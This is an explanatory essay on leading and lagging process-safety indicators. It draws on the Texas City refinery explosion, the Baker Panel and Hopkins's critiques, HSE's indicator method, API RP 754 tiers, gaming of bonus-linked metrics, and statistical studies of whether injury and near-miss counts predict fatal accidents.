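# Leading and lagging safety indicators: choosing and testing early warnings of major accidents and AI risk

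## What leading and lagging indicators are

Safety indicators are measurements that an organisation takes regularly to judge how well it controls a hazard. Safety specialists usually divide them into lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts failures or harm that have already occurred, such as leaks or injuries. A leading indicator, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection, is supposed to show before an accident whether protection is working or weakening. The terms come from economics, where a leading indicator is a series of figures that changes direction before the economy does. Much of the current debate about leading and lagging safety indicators goes back to a 2005 explosion at a Texas oil refinery and to what investigators found in the refinery's own figures.

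### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for high-octane petrol. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine safety at its five US refineries. Former Secretary of State James Baker chaired the panel, and its report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) is generally known as the Baker report.

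Texas City was doing well by the measure that BP watched most closely, the recordable injury rate. This is the number of injuries needing more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Before the explosion, the site's rate was one third of the industry average, a CSB figure that the sociologist Andrew Hopkins cites in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009). In July 2004, site managers told a visiting BP chief executive that the rate was the "best ever", according to CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

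Three major accidents happened the same year. In March a furnace pipe ruptured, and the fire caused $30 million in damage. In May a contractor died in a fall inside a tower. In September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally. Hopkins notes that the official injury rate excludes fatalities, so none of the deaths counted against it.

Meanwhile, the refinery was having more losses of containment, which are events in which material escapes from the pipes and vessels meant to hold it. The Baker Panel obtained the refinery's counts, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, an increase of 52 per cent in two years. The vent system of the unit that exploded had also released serious quantities of flammable material four times between 1995 and the day of the accident. Each release formed a vapour cloud at ground level, and by luck none ignited.

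The two sets of figures diverged because they measure different hazards. Personal safety is the control of everyday hazards to individual workers, such as falls, electric shocks and vehicle accidents. Process safety is the control of hazards from the industrial process itself, especially releases of toxic or flammable material, which can kill many people at once. Training and machine guards do much to control personal hazards. Controlling process hazards depends on a long series of alarms, relief valves, inspections and operating procedures, most of which the people at risk don't control. Since everyday accidents cause most injuries, an injury rate reflects personal safety almost entirely. A refinery can therefore lower its injury rate by preventing falls even as its pipes corrode.

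Admiral Frank Bowman, a member of the Panel, told Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman* (2007) that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. After three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP had already acknowledged that such rates could give "a false sense of security". CBS News reported that CSB also faulted the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates and neglecting rare catastrophes.

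### How HSE and the Baker Panel defined the terms

The year before the Panel reported, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), often cited as HSG254. The guide is based on a model of accidents that the psychologist James Reason made famous. Reason drew an organisation's defences as layers, one behind another, like slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each layer are weaknesses, such as an alarm that no longer works or a procedure that a shift has stopped following. A fault that gets through one layer usually stops at the next. A major accident happens when the holes in several layers line up, although HSE adds that a bad enough failure in a single critical layer can be sufficient.

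Each layer, in HSE's version, is a risk control system: the equipment, people and procedures that guard against one particular way an accident can happen. HSE asks companies to attach a pair of indicators to every critical one. The leading indicator finds holes through routine checks. The lagging indicator records holes that come to light after an incident, and the incident need not have hurt anyone; a near miss is enough. HSE calls the pairing "dual assurance". All protective systems decay if nobody attends to them, and the hope is that one indicator or the other will expose a hole before it lines up with the rest. (The guide also sets out a six-step method for choosing the pairs.)

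A lagging indicator in HSE's sense can therefore still come early enough to help prevent an accident. When an alarm fails during normal operation, the failure is a lagging indicator for the alarm system, but it may be a very early warning of the explosion the alarm is meant to prevent.

The Baker Panel distinguished leading from lagging indicators by how a company gets its information. Reactive monitoring, which means recording and investigating injuries, incidents and damage, produces lagging indicators such as losses of containment and failures of safety-critical alarms. Active monitoring, which means routine inspection and testing, produces leading indicators such as the percentage of equipment past due for inspection. The Panel acknowledged that equipment can still fail when every inspection is up to date.

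Its seventh recommendation was that BP adopt an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety, and work with CSB, industry and trade unions towards a set that all refineries and chemical plants could share. The Panel wanted a reasonable set in use within six months, on the ground that a long search for a perfect one would probably do more harm than good. As a stopgap it designed a lagging measure, the process incident index:

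index = (fires + explosions + hazardous releases + process-related injuries and deaths) × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

If a plant's 200 employees each work 2,000 hours in a year and the plant has five such events that year, it scores 5 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 2.5. The Panel set the threshold for a "fire" very low. A short circuit in a 120-volt switch counts, and so does soot found inside a distillation tower.

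### Hopkins's criticism

Hopkins responded to the Baker report within four months, in a working paper also called *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2007). *Safety Science* published a revised version two years later. He starts with a passage in which the Panel blamed BP for relying on lagging measures when it needed leading ones. Hopkins answers that the injury rate misled BP because it measured personal safety, not because it was a lagging indicator. The two distinctions are independent. A company can have leading measures of personal safety, such as whether safety audits take place on time, and lagging measures of process safety, such as the number of leaks. The Panel can hardly have objected to lagging indicators as such, since its own index is one.

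This seems right, although the muddle is confined to a few sentences. Elsewhere the Panel stated clearly that injury rates do not measure the risk of a major accident. The refinery's records support Hopkins more than the article shows. The Baker Panel also printed the number of overdue inspections at Texas City, which it classed as a leading indicator. That number fell from 2,105 in 2002 to 1,788 in 2004, while losses of containment rose by half. Whole classes of equipment are missing from the inspection data in some years, so the fall may mean little. But a manager who trusted the leading figure over the lagging one would have concluded that the plant was getting safer.

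Hopkins then asks what lagging indicators lag behind, and finds that the Panel did not stick to one answer. If they measure harm, leaks and failed alarms should not count, because most do no harm. If they measure failures of any kind, a process that drifts outside its safe limits should also count, but people do not normally class it as lagging. The usual explanation is that lagging indicators lag behind the work of managing safety, and so come too late to describe its present state, but when there are several hundred leaks a year, their number describes that state rather well.

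Hopkins argues that an indicator should count events that happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. Whether they do depends on the scale, which Hopkins calls a zoom effect. A whole industry has enough deaths each year for a regulator to follow the death rate, but a single site may go many years without one, so its managers need to count something more common, such as injuries. For major process accidents at one site, the number of leaks may work. Some of the most important warnings are unusual events that can't be tracked as a rate, but a company should still look for them and act on them. For example, before the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, some equipment became abnormally cold, which should have alarmed the staff.

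Turning to the HSE guide, Hopkins finds three types of measure in it, and labels them A, B and C:

- Activity measures (type A) count safety work done, such as the share of alarm tests completed on schedule.
- Test-failure measures (type B) count protections found faulty during planned checks, such as the share of alarms that fail when tested.
- In-use failure measures (type C) count protections that failed when they were needed in normal operation.

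HSE sorts these into leading and lagging indicators in three incompatible ways. Its formal definition of a leading indicator refers to holes discovered during routine checks, which covers test failures but leaves activity measures unclassified. Its worked examples of leading indicators include both test failures and activity measures. Elsewhere it describes leading indicators as measures of inputs and lagging indicators as signs that a desired outcome has not been achieved, which makes an alarm that fails its test a lagging indicator. One of HSE's examples of a lagging indicator fits this last description, since it counts alarms that fail "either in use or during testing".

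| Type of measure | By the formal definition | By most of the examples | By the input/outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Activity | Not classified | Leading | Leading |
| B. Test failure | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C. In-use failure | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins still admired the guide for directing attention to whether each control works, and thought the label secondary. Of the three types, activity measures are the weakest evidence, because a plant may be behind with its tests while all its alarms work, or test every alarm on time and find that many have failed. Hopkins ranks in-use failures first, because each one means that a potential accident has already passed through some of the layers. Reducing these failures is the top priority unless they are too rare to count, in which case the company should move back along the chain towards tests and activities, but "only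 so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences".

### Who would keep the distinction

*Safety Science* published the article in 2009 with many replies from academics and practitioners. Chabane Mazri of INERIS, the French institute for industrial risk, reviewed the exchange in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (2024). Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson wanted to keep the distinction, though they disagreed about what it meant. Woods, Wreathall (in a reply titled "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!") and Zwetsloot preferred to discuss other questions. Zwetsloot's was whether organisations learn anything from their indicators.

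In his closing response, *Reply to comments* (2009), Hopkins traced much of the disagreement to two views of what an indicator leads or lags. Mazri explains that for HSE, an indicator is leading or lagging relative to a particular barrier. On the older view, the reference point is the loss of containment, so anything before the leak is leading and anything after it is lagging. An alarm that fails in use before anything has leaked is therefore lagging for HSE but leading on the older view. Mazri finds another meaning in Kjellén and others, who call an indicator leading if it anticipates changes in the organisation's vulnerability, for better or worse.

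Near misses show why the choice of word can matter. Many companies call them leading indicators because they come before the big accident. Ian Travers, who helped to write the HSE guide, objects in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!* (2016) that a near miss is an unwanted outcome of a control that has already failed, and that people who label it a "near miss" too easily dismiss it as good luck. Travers gives the example of filling a tank. The control system is meant to stop the liquid at a set level, well below the high-level alarm. If the liquid rises past that level, filling control has failed, even if the alarm never sounds, and next time the alarm and the cut-out may not work either. Travers would keep the labels but thinks the information matters much more, and would give lagging indicators a higher standing. Travers argues that the fashion for leading indicators pushes companies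 into "obscure and low value metrics". This view is close to the ranking given by Hopkins, who criticised the HSE guide.

Mazri goes furthest and would stop classifying process safety indicators as leading or lagging, because the two classes neither group similar indicators together nor stay distinct. Economists broadly agree on what a turning point in the economy is, but safety specialists have no agreed event that an indicator should lead or lag. They may have in mind a leak, a weakened barrier or a change in the organisation, so the same number can be leading for one department and lagging for another. Mazri does not dispute that managers need advance warning, and proposes describing each indicator by its metric, the theory of safety behind it and how people use it.

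The objection is strong when an indicator is called leading or lagging without saying in relation to what, but weaker against HSE's version, which specifies this. HSE's version also has a practical advantage, which Mazri grants. Mearns, another of the 2009 contributors, had asked how lagging indicators can show that safety improved if a manager puts effort into the leading ones. Within a single risk control system the question is manageable, because the path from the activity to its result is short. A plant can check whether timely maintenance goes with fewer equipment failures in use. The path from timely maintenance to an explosion is long, other barriers intervene, and explosions are too rare at any one site to make the same comparison.

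## Choosing indicators for a major hazard

HSE's guide began as a list of about 20 indicators, which Travers and a colleague drew up after the Grangemouth incidents and hoped every hazardous site could use. Companies replied that their plants worked differently, and a rewritten list fitted no better. As Travers recalled at a public hearing held by CSB (2012), the pair gave up on the list and wrote a method for choosing indicators instead.

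### The six steps

The first step is to appoint someone to champion the indicators, form a team that includes employees who know how the company's safety systems decay, and get senior managers to agree on what they need to know. HSE illustrates the other steps with a chemical storage business that has two tank farms of 80 tanks each. Ships deliver petrol, hexane, sulphuric acid and other dangerous liquids to a jetty, pipelines carry them to the tanks, and road tankers take them away.

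In the second step, the team names the accidents that could happen and their immediate causes. At the storage site, liquid could escape from a tank, a pipeline or a tanker, and it could catch fire or explode. The causes include wear, corrosion, overfilling and valves left open.

The third step is to list the risk control systems that guard against each cause. The site relies, for instance, on competent staff, operating procedures, instruments and alarms, and good communication during transfers to prevent overfilling. The team then states the outcome that each system must deliver and sets one lagging indicator to show whether it does. Agreeing on the outcome can be hard. Travers told the CSB hearing that seven or eight people who ran a refinery's permit-to-work system, which authorises hazardous maintenance jobs, needed six hours to agree on its purpose and what would count as success.

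In the fourth step, the team identifies the critical elements of each system: the tasks that must go right every time, the parts that tend to deteriorate and the activities that staff carry out most often. The team gives each critical element a leading indicator with a tolerance, the point at which a shortfall is reported to senior managers. HSE insists that the management team set the tolerance, not the person responsible for the activity, because it determines when managers will step in. Otherwise, a maintenance supervisor could decide how late his or her own work could run before senior managers were told.

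The fifth step is to collect and report the figures, preferably through one person and on a single sheet. The sheet should put each lagging indicator beside the leading indicators for the same control, so that managers can compare them. The sixth step is to review the results, the tolerances and, every few years, the choice of indicators, because a new process, a redesigned plant or the loss of experienced staff can make the existing indicators irrelevant.

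HSE wants a small set of indicators because busy managers lose interest in a long list, data cost money to collect, and trouble in one control system should prompt a wider review anyway. At the storage site, each system gets one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones. Nine systems still produce 24 indicators, which is more than most executives will read every month. HSE suggests that larger organisations summarise the indicators for senior managers, for example with a site-level traffic light that turns red if any plant's light is red.

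### One control worked through

The storage site's instruments and alarms must correctly show when a process goes outside its safe limits. HSE considers four lagging indicators for this outcome. Three count particular consequences, such as tanks overflowing because a level alarm failed. HSE chooses the fourth, the number of critical instruments and alarms that fail in use or in testing, because it includes the other three.

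HSE also considers four candidates for leading indicators. It keeps two activity measures, the shares of tests and repairs completed on schedule. It drops the share of alarms that work when tested, reasoning that the testing and maintenance system covers it. For pumps, valves and hoses, by contrast, HSE prefers the share of equipment that performs to specification over progress with the inspection schedule, because performance is "much closer to the desired outcome". That reasoning is sound and applies to alarms too.

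Suppose, for example, that the site has 200 critical alarms, each due for its annual test. Technicians test 190 (95 per cent) on time and find 12 of those faulty (6.3 per cent). In the same year, three alarms fail in use.

A manager can see from the 95 per cent that testing is nearly up to date, but not whether the alarms work, whether the technicians tested them properly, or which ten they missed. Ten alarms that fell due in the last week of the year are less worrying than ten that nobody tests because they are hard to reach.

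The 6.3 per cent figure means that about one in 16 alarms would not have sounded. It doesn't show how long they had been out of action. If faults arise evenly through the year, the average faulty alarm had not worked for six months when the technician arrived, so about 3 per cent of the alarms are out of action at any given moment. The figure also doesn't measure how quickly the site repairs them, which is a good reason to keep HSE's indicator for repairs.

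The three failures in use are the most serious, because each time the process had gone outside its limits without a warning, and something else, or luck, prevented an accident. The count does not show how often the site needed its alarms. Three failures in 30 emergencies would be a failure rate of 10 per cent, and three in 300 would be 1 per cent. It also leaves out any failure that nobody noticed.

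HSE's lagging indicator would add the 12 and the three to give 15, a total that can mislead. Suppose next year the technicians test only 100 alarms and find six faulty, while failures in use double to six. The total falls from 15 to 12, even though the site is testing fewer alarms and more alarms are failing in use. The leading indicator would show the drop in testing, but the lagging one would appear to improve. It is better to report the two kinds of failure separately.

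### When the indicators disagree

HSE gives two rules for interpreting a mismatch between leading and lagging indicators. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging indicator is satisfactory, the leading indicators are probably too far removed from the control that matters. HSE's example is a site that measures how many staff have completed induction training when competence at a particular task matters more. If the leading indicators are on target and closely linked to the control, but the lagging indicator is poor, the control itself probably does not work.

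The invented alarm figures fit the rule about ineffective controls. Testing is on schedule, yet 15 alarms failed, so the tests may be too far apart or the alarms may be unsuited to their job. Texas City's records showed the same pattern before the explosion, with fewer overdue inspections and more leaks. Another possible explanation is that the control is well designed but people are carrying it out badly.

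The rule about measuring in the wrong place is more dangerous, because it assumes that a good lagging result reflects good protection rather than luck. A site that averages one serious leak every five years will have a clean record in most years, even after its protection has become noticeably worse. In the months before an accident, a useful leading indicator should show poor results while the lagging results are still good. A manager who followed the rule mechanically could therefore discard the indicator when it was most needed.

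The inference is safer if the lagging indicator counts something common, such as faulty alarms, rather than something rare, such as fires. Travers, Beckett and Carter (2008), in *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management*, recommend setting lagging indicators at the earliest deviation that a site can reasonably detect, such as excess pressure in a reactor or low flow in a pipeline. These deviations happen often enough to give a reasonable amount of data. If tests are overdue but the lagging figures look good, a manager can also ask technicians to test a sample of the overdue alarms before anyone decides that the schedule doesn't matter.

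### What to count at each scale

Hopkins's rule for the same problem is to count failures in use where they are common, and otherwise to move back towards their causes only as far as necessary. This limit matters because each step back adds an assumption, for example that a trained operator is competent.

Hopkins applies the rule at several scales in *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, a paper for the CSB's inquiry into the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. A rise from one leak a year to two may be chance, but a rise from 100 to 200 almost certainly means something has got worse.

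Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, are rare even across a whole region. The Gulf of Mexico had 39 between 1992 and 2006, or two to three a year, which Hopkins considers too few for a useful rate. The immediate precursor to a blowout is a kick, an unwanted flow of fluid into the well, which is more common. One well may have too few kicks for a count to be useful, but a company can count them across all its wells, and a regulator can count them across the region.

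A single rig may need to track the earlier conditions that lead to kicks, such as drilling mud that is too light. It can also measure how quickly its crew responds. At Macondo the drillers took about 40 minutes to recognise the final kick, and by then it was too late. BP and its drilling contractor, Transocean, had been simulating kicks unannounced, perhaps once a week, and timing the crew's response. Hopkins suggests using such tests as an indicator for the rig.

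An indicator that is easy to count must also track the risk of a major accident. Oil spills are common on rigs, and some of the people CSB interviewed regarded them as a measure of process safety. Most spills come from burst hydraulic hoses. Reducing them limits pollution of the sea, but Hopkins points out that they are not precursors to a major accident. A rig could halve its spills without making a blowout any less likely. Treating spills as a measure of process safety is a less obvious form of the mistake BP made with injuries at Texas City.

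### The four tiers of RP 754

After Texas City, CSB asked the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's US trade association, to develop a common set of indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants. The union withdrew in 2009 to protest the balance of the drafting committee, and API published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010. The practice sorts indicators into four tiers, which API (2024) describes in training slides. The release thresholds in the table come from *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineers' and industry body.

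| Tier | What it counts | Examples | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the gravest consequences | A death or an injury that causes days off work; fire damage above $100,000; at least 500 kg of flammable gas within an hour | Public reporting and comparison between companies |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A recordable injury; fire damage above $2,500; at least 50 kg of flammable gas within an hour | Public reporting and comparison between companies |
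| 3 | Challenges to protection that stop short of Tiers 1 and 2 | A process outside its safe limits; a relief valve that has to open; a failed equipment test | Internal |
| 4 | Performance of the safety management system | Training completed on schedule; safety actions closed; compliance with work permits | Internal |

These thresholds predate the fourth edition, which API (2026) published in August. That edition adjusts the cost thresholds for inflation and refines how companies assess fires, explosions and releases.

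Tier 3 includes both test failures and failures in use, and Tier 4 consists largely of activity measures. CCPS regards Tier 2 events as leading indicators for Tier 1, because a small release reveals weaknesses that could later cause a large one. For Tiers 1 and 2, companies calculate a rate per 200,000 hours worked, as the Baker Panel did for its index. The definitions can produce odd results. For example, ten barrels of petrol leaking from a pipe within an hour are a Tier 1 event, but the same amount leaking steadily over two weeks falls into neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2.

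Hopkins chooses between the tiers by whether there are enough events to count. An industry, a large company or a very large refinery should concentrate on Tiers 1 and 2 and try to drive the rate down. Many individual sites have too few Tier 1 and 2 events, so they need Tiers 3 and 4.

At the 2012 hearing, Manuel Gomez of CSB said a statistician hired by the agency had calculated that at many sites with 500 to 1,000 workers, the annual rate of Tier 1 and 2 events would have to double before the data could reliably show a change. Gomez also objected that Tiers 3 and 4 have no standard definitions, so the same performance might earn an A at one site and a C minus at another. API maintains that these indicators are too specific to each facility to compare across the industry.

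Both have a point, which leaves a gap in the standard. Events that everyone defines the same way are too rare to reveal much about most sites, and events common enough to be informative cannot be compared between companies. The gap matters more to regulators and neighbours who want to know which plants are dangerous than to a site's own managers, who mostly need to compare their plant's results from year to year. CSB nevertheless closed its recommendation as acceptably met in 2022. Its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) notes that the drafting committee still lacked the regulators, environmental groups and scientific experts the board had hoped it would include.

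### Pay and gaming

A good indicator achieves nothing if managers ignore it. Texas City was already counting its leaks before the explosion, but the count did not matter to BP. After the explosion, the company began sending its senior executives quarterly figures on leaks, fires, overdue inspections and other process safety measures, according to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013). Tying executives' pay to the figures is a stronger way to get their attention.

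BP's bonus scheme at Texas City did not reward process safety, according to the CSB findings that Hopkins sets out in *Thinking about process safety indicators*. For most of the workforce, cost-cutting determined 50 per cent of the bonus and safety 10 per cent, with safety measured by the number of recordable injuries. Senior managers had individual contracts in which health, safety and environment together typically counted for less than 20 per cent, and none of the safety measures concerned process safety. Although safety counted for little, the bonuses seem to have had an effect, because the reported injury rate fell to a very low level. In 2004, a year when three workers died, BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce to reward the improvement.

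The Baker Panel wanted a significant proportion of refinery managers' pay, and of other workers' bonuses, to depend on process safety goals. Hopkins agrees in principle but warns that once money is at stake, people have a reason to manage the indicator rather than the hazard. Activity measures are especially vulnerable, because people can often do more of an activity by doing it badly. A team can close more audit actions by closing them superficially, and a company can train more people by training them less well. At the storage site, technicians could raise their score from 95 to 100 per cent by rushing the last ten tests. Hopkins would investigate the reasons for a poor score before cutting a department's bonus, because the department may have too few staff, in which case the cut will only encourage shortcuts.

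Failure counts are harder to manipulate, but people still do it. The simplest way is to discourage reporting. Another is to change how events are classified. The weight of a gas release, for example, is estimated from the pressure, the duration and the size of the hole, so the estimate can be adjusted to fall below a threshold. Hopkins thinks kicks are a fairly robust measure because they are unambiguous and hard to hide. Near misses are much less robust. CSB's chairman told the CSB hearing that Texas City, after the accident, could report as many as 23,000 near misses a year under one definition and a few hundred under another. CCPS points out that when a company starts a reporting programme, a rise in near misses is often a good sign, because staff have become more alert. A bonus for reducing near misses would reward staff for not reporting them.

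Better measures can solve part of the problem. Travers and colleagues suggest starting with the share of staff trained in a critical task, and later replacing it with the share who carry out the task safely when observed. The second measure takes more work to collect, but holding more courses will not improve it unless staff learn from them.

Hopkins would also base each person's targets on what that person can influence. A personnel manager can do little about gas leaks but can make sure that competent people fill the safety-critical jobs. Such a target need not be numerical. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins describes a chief executive who sets objectives for each senior manager, judges how far the manager has met them and adjusts pay accordingly. Hopkins doubts that safety bonuses give top executives much financial motivation, since they can earn far more from their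 shares. Any effect on them probably comes through reputation and pride.

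## Testing whether an indicator predicts accidents

Tying pay to an indicator makes sense only if the indicator is related to accidents. An indicator's predictive validity is how well its current value predicts later accidents. A team can follow all six of HSE's steps and still choose indicators with no predictive validity, because the method relies on the team's beliefs about what causes accidents. In *A literature review on safety performance indicators*, a report for the Dutch government, Bellamy and Sol (2012) observed that the strength of the link between indicators and safety is generally unknown.

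### What a valid warning must do

A valid warning indicator has to change early enough before an accident for someone to act. Bellamy and Sol cite an analysis of Dutch chemical incidents from 2008 to 2010, which found that in more than half of them staff could not detect the deviation because nothing indicated it. No indicator built on the plant's own records would have caught those deviations.

The indicator also has to change because the risk has changed, not merely because staff have started to report more, as can happen with near misses. It should separate dangerous sites from safe ones, which it can't do if every site scores between 98 and 100 per cent. Some measures pass this last test but fail the others. For instance, the tonnage of flammable liquid on a site may mark it as dangerous for decades without showing that its protection is getting worse.

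### Why most alarms are false

Even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms when the accident is rare. Suppose one site in 1,000 has a major accident each year, and an indicator flags 90 per cent of the sites that are about to have one and 10 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 sites, ten will have an accident, and the indicator flags nine of them. It also flags 999 of the 9,990 sites that will not have one. Only nine of the 1,008 alarms, or one in 112, are correct.

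The value of such an indicator depends on how people use it. A flagged site is about nine times as likely as the average site to have an accident, while an unflagged site has about a one in 9,000 chance of having one. A regulator who inspects the flagged sites would visit a tenth of the industry and reach nine of the ten sites that are in trouble. Shutting down every flagged site would be unjustified, because nearly all of them are safe. Half of the alarms would be right only if the share of safe sites wrongly flagged fell from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

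Alarms are much more likely to be correct when the event they predict is common. If one site in five has a leak each year, 69 per cent of the same indicator's alarms are correct. This also supports Hopkins's rule of counting frequent events, although someone then has to show that the leaks are related to major accidents.

Because major accidents are rare, the indicator is also hard to test. A company with 50 of these sites would wait 20 years, on average, for one major accident to compare with its records.

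### How much of an injury rate is chance

Injuries are far more common than explosions, but still rare enough for chance to dominate the figures at most companies. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, worked out by how much. (TRIR is the recordable injury rate.) They treat each hour of work as a separate trial with the same tiny chance of an injury. The number of injuries then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. If a company should expect λ injuries in a period, the probability that it has exactly N is:

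P(N) = λ^N × e^(−λ) ÷ N!

A company with 100 full-time workers works a total of 200,000 hours a year. If its true rate stays at 1 injury per 200,000 hours, chance alone will give it no injuries in 37 per cent of years, one in 37 per cent, two in 18 per cent, and three or more in 8 per cent.

Managers face the reverse problem, since they know the count and want the true rate. For rare events, the formula that Hallowell and colleagues use for a 95 per cent confidence interval comes to approximately:

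N + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(N + 0.96)

One injury in 200,000 hours gives an interval of 2.92 ± 2.74, so the count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66 injuries per 200,000 hours. If the company has two injuries in the same number of hours the next year, the interval is 0.55 to 7.29. The two intervals largely overlap, so the number of injuries could double without any change in the true rate.

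Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many hours of data. To estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company needs data on about 1,540 injuries, which means about 300 million hours, or a year's work for some 150,000 people. Companies nevertheless routinely report the rate to two decimal places.

Hallowell and colleagues conclude that comparing companies by this rate is almost never valid, which seems too strong for large companies. With 10 million hours, the work of 5,000 people in a year, the interval around a rate of 1.0 runs from 0.76 to 1.32. That is too wide to distinguish 1.0 from 1.2, but narrow enough to distinguish 1.0 from 2.0. However, the formula assumes that injuries are independent. A single fire can burn several people at once, so real counts probably vary more than the formula allows.

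In the journal version, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) also describe fitting a statistical model to the past injury rates of each of ten construction companies and checking how well it predicted later rates. They report that the rate is 96 to 98 per cent random, that useful predictions require at least 100 months of data, and that changes in the rate are not associated with deaths.

The article's total of 3.26 trillion hours worked over 15 years cannot be right. It equals 217 billion hours a year, or about 109 million full-time workers, which is about 11 million for each of the ten construction companies. The 2020 version has "over 3 trillion" hours, and its summary page gives the period as 17 years. If "trillion" is a slip for "billion", the companies averaged about 11,000 workers each, which would be plausible, but that is a guess. No correction seems to have appeared, and *Scoping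 Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) repeated the figure without comment.

Anyone can check the Poisson arithmetic with a calculator, without using these records. The findings about randomness and deaths rely on the records, so they deserve less confidence until someone explains the number. Hallowell and colleagues also explain "96 to 98 per cent random" by saying that the best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials, but this does not show that chance causes 96 per cent of the variation. They do not give the number of deaths either, so it is hard to judge whether ten companies had enough of them to reveal a modest association.

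### Near misses and deaths in US mines

*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) covered many more sites, 24,910 US mines between 2006 and 2017. It tested whether the injuries and near misses at a mine in one year predicted a fatal event there the next year, adjusting for hours worked. There were 413 fatal events, with each disaster counted as one event however many people it killed.

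| Each additional event in one year | Change in the odds of a fatal event the next year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | +3% | +1% to +5% |
| Injury without lost or restricted days | +4% | +1% to +7% |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | +2% | +1% to +3% |
| Permanently disabling injury | +13% | −17% to +54% |

The first three results are statistically significant but small. The averages in the article imply that a fatal event happened in about 2.3 of every 1,000 mine-years. Ten additional near misses would raise that to about 3.1, so a mine with a bad record would still almost certainly get through the next year without a death.

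Size accounts for much of the pattern, since a mine with more workers has more of every kind of accident. Hours worked was the strongest predictor in every model. The researchers adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine, and their sample ranged from coal mines to sand and gravel pits. A coal mine may consistently have more near misses and more deaths than a gravel pit of the same size. If so, near misses help identify dangerous mines, as tonnage does for storage sites, but they don't necessarily show that a particular mine is becoming more dangerous.

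Mines reported 67 per cent more near misses in the year after a fatal event. Injuries did not rise significantly, though they probably would have if the mines had become more dangerous. The likelier explanation, which Yorio and colleagues favour, is that a death makes people pay attention and report more. A rise in reported near misses can therefore accompany greater danger before a death or greater vigilance after one, and the count alone is not enough to tell them apart.

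The results for injuries also changed between analyses. In an earlier analysis of overlapping data, Yorio and Moore found that permanently disabling injuries predicted deaths and lesser injuries did not. The later result was the reverse. Only near misses predicted deaths both times. Yorio and colleagues also cite studies of construction and aviation in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths, and a comparison of US states in which low injury rates went with high death rates. Companies that hide minor injuries would produce this pattern.

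The mining and construction results conflict only if the construction finding is taken to mean that minor events are never related to deaths. An increase of a few per cent in the odds is detectable across thousands of mines but would not be in the records of ten companies. The two studies also counted different things. US mines must report certain events that can easily kill, such as roof falls, explosions and failures of hoisting equipment, even when nobody is hurt, whereas most recordable injuries in construction could not have been fatal. Bellamy's study of 23,000 serious incidents fits this explanation, because it found that minor incidents carried information about severe ones only within the same category of hazard.

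### When influence runs both ways

Accidents can affect the indicators used to predict them. Yorio and colleagues describe two studies that tested for this effect. Kongsvik and colleagues (2011) surveyed 2,188 workers on 28 offshore oil and gas installations about safety climate, meaning how employees perceive the priority of safety at work. The answers predicted incidents over the following 12 months, but incidents over the previous 12 months also predicted the answers. Lingard and colleagues (2017) followed one infrastructure project for five years. Safety briefings, audits and observations of workers' behaviour predicted later injury rates. Injury rates also predicted later changes in the number of briefings and audits, presumably because managers were reacting to the injuries. An analyst who chooses the wrong interval between measuring briefings and measuring injuries could wrongly conclude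 that briefings cause injuries.

Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, did a similar test at 62 sites of a multinational chemical manufacturer. They asked 7,728 employees to rate 12 statements about process safety and compared each site's average with its incidents in the year before and the year after. The best predictor was "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site". Its correlation was −0.44 with minor fires and explosions in the following year and −0.40 with those in the previous year (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship). Sites where employees agreed that problems were promptly corrected also had fewer such fires.

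The evidence that housekeeping predicts accidents is weaker than it looks. Of the 288 correlations in the tables, 15 are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 14. Those 15 are probably not due to chance alone, because all are in the expected direction and all but one belong to the two statements about housekeeping and prompt correction. But Payne and colleagues describe no adjustment for the size of the site, and a large site may well be both untidier and more prone to fires. The correlations are also about as strong with earlier incidents as with later ones, which suggests lasting differences between sites rather than a warning of change. There were too few of the worst incidents, those with more than $150,000 of damage, to analyse.

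### Choosing the outcome to predict

Many attempts to validate a leading indicator use the injury rate as the outcome, so noise in that rate makes their results noisy too. Hallowell and colleagues acknowledge that they did this in several of their earlier studies, including the one of the infrastructure project.

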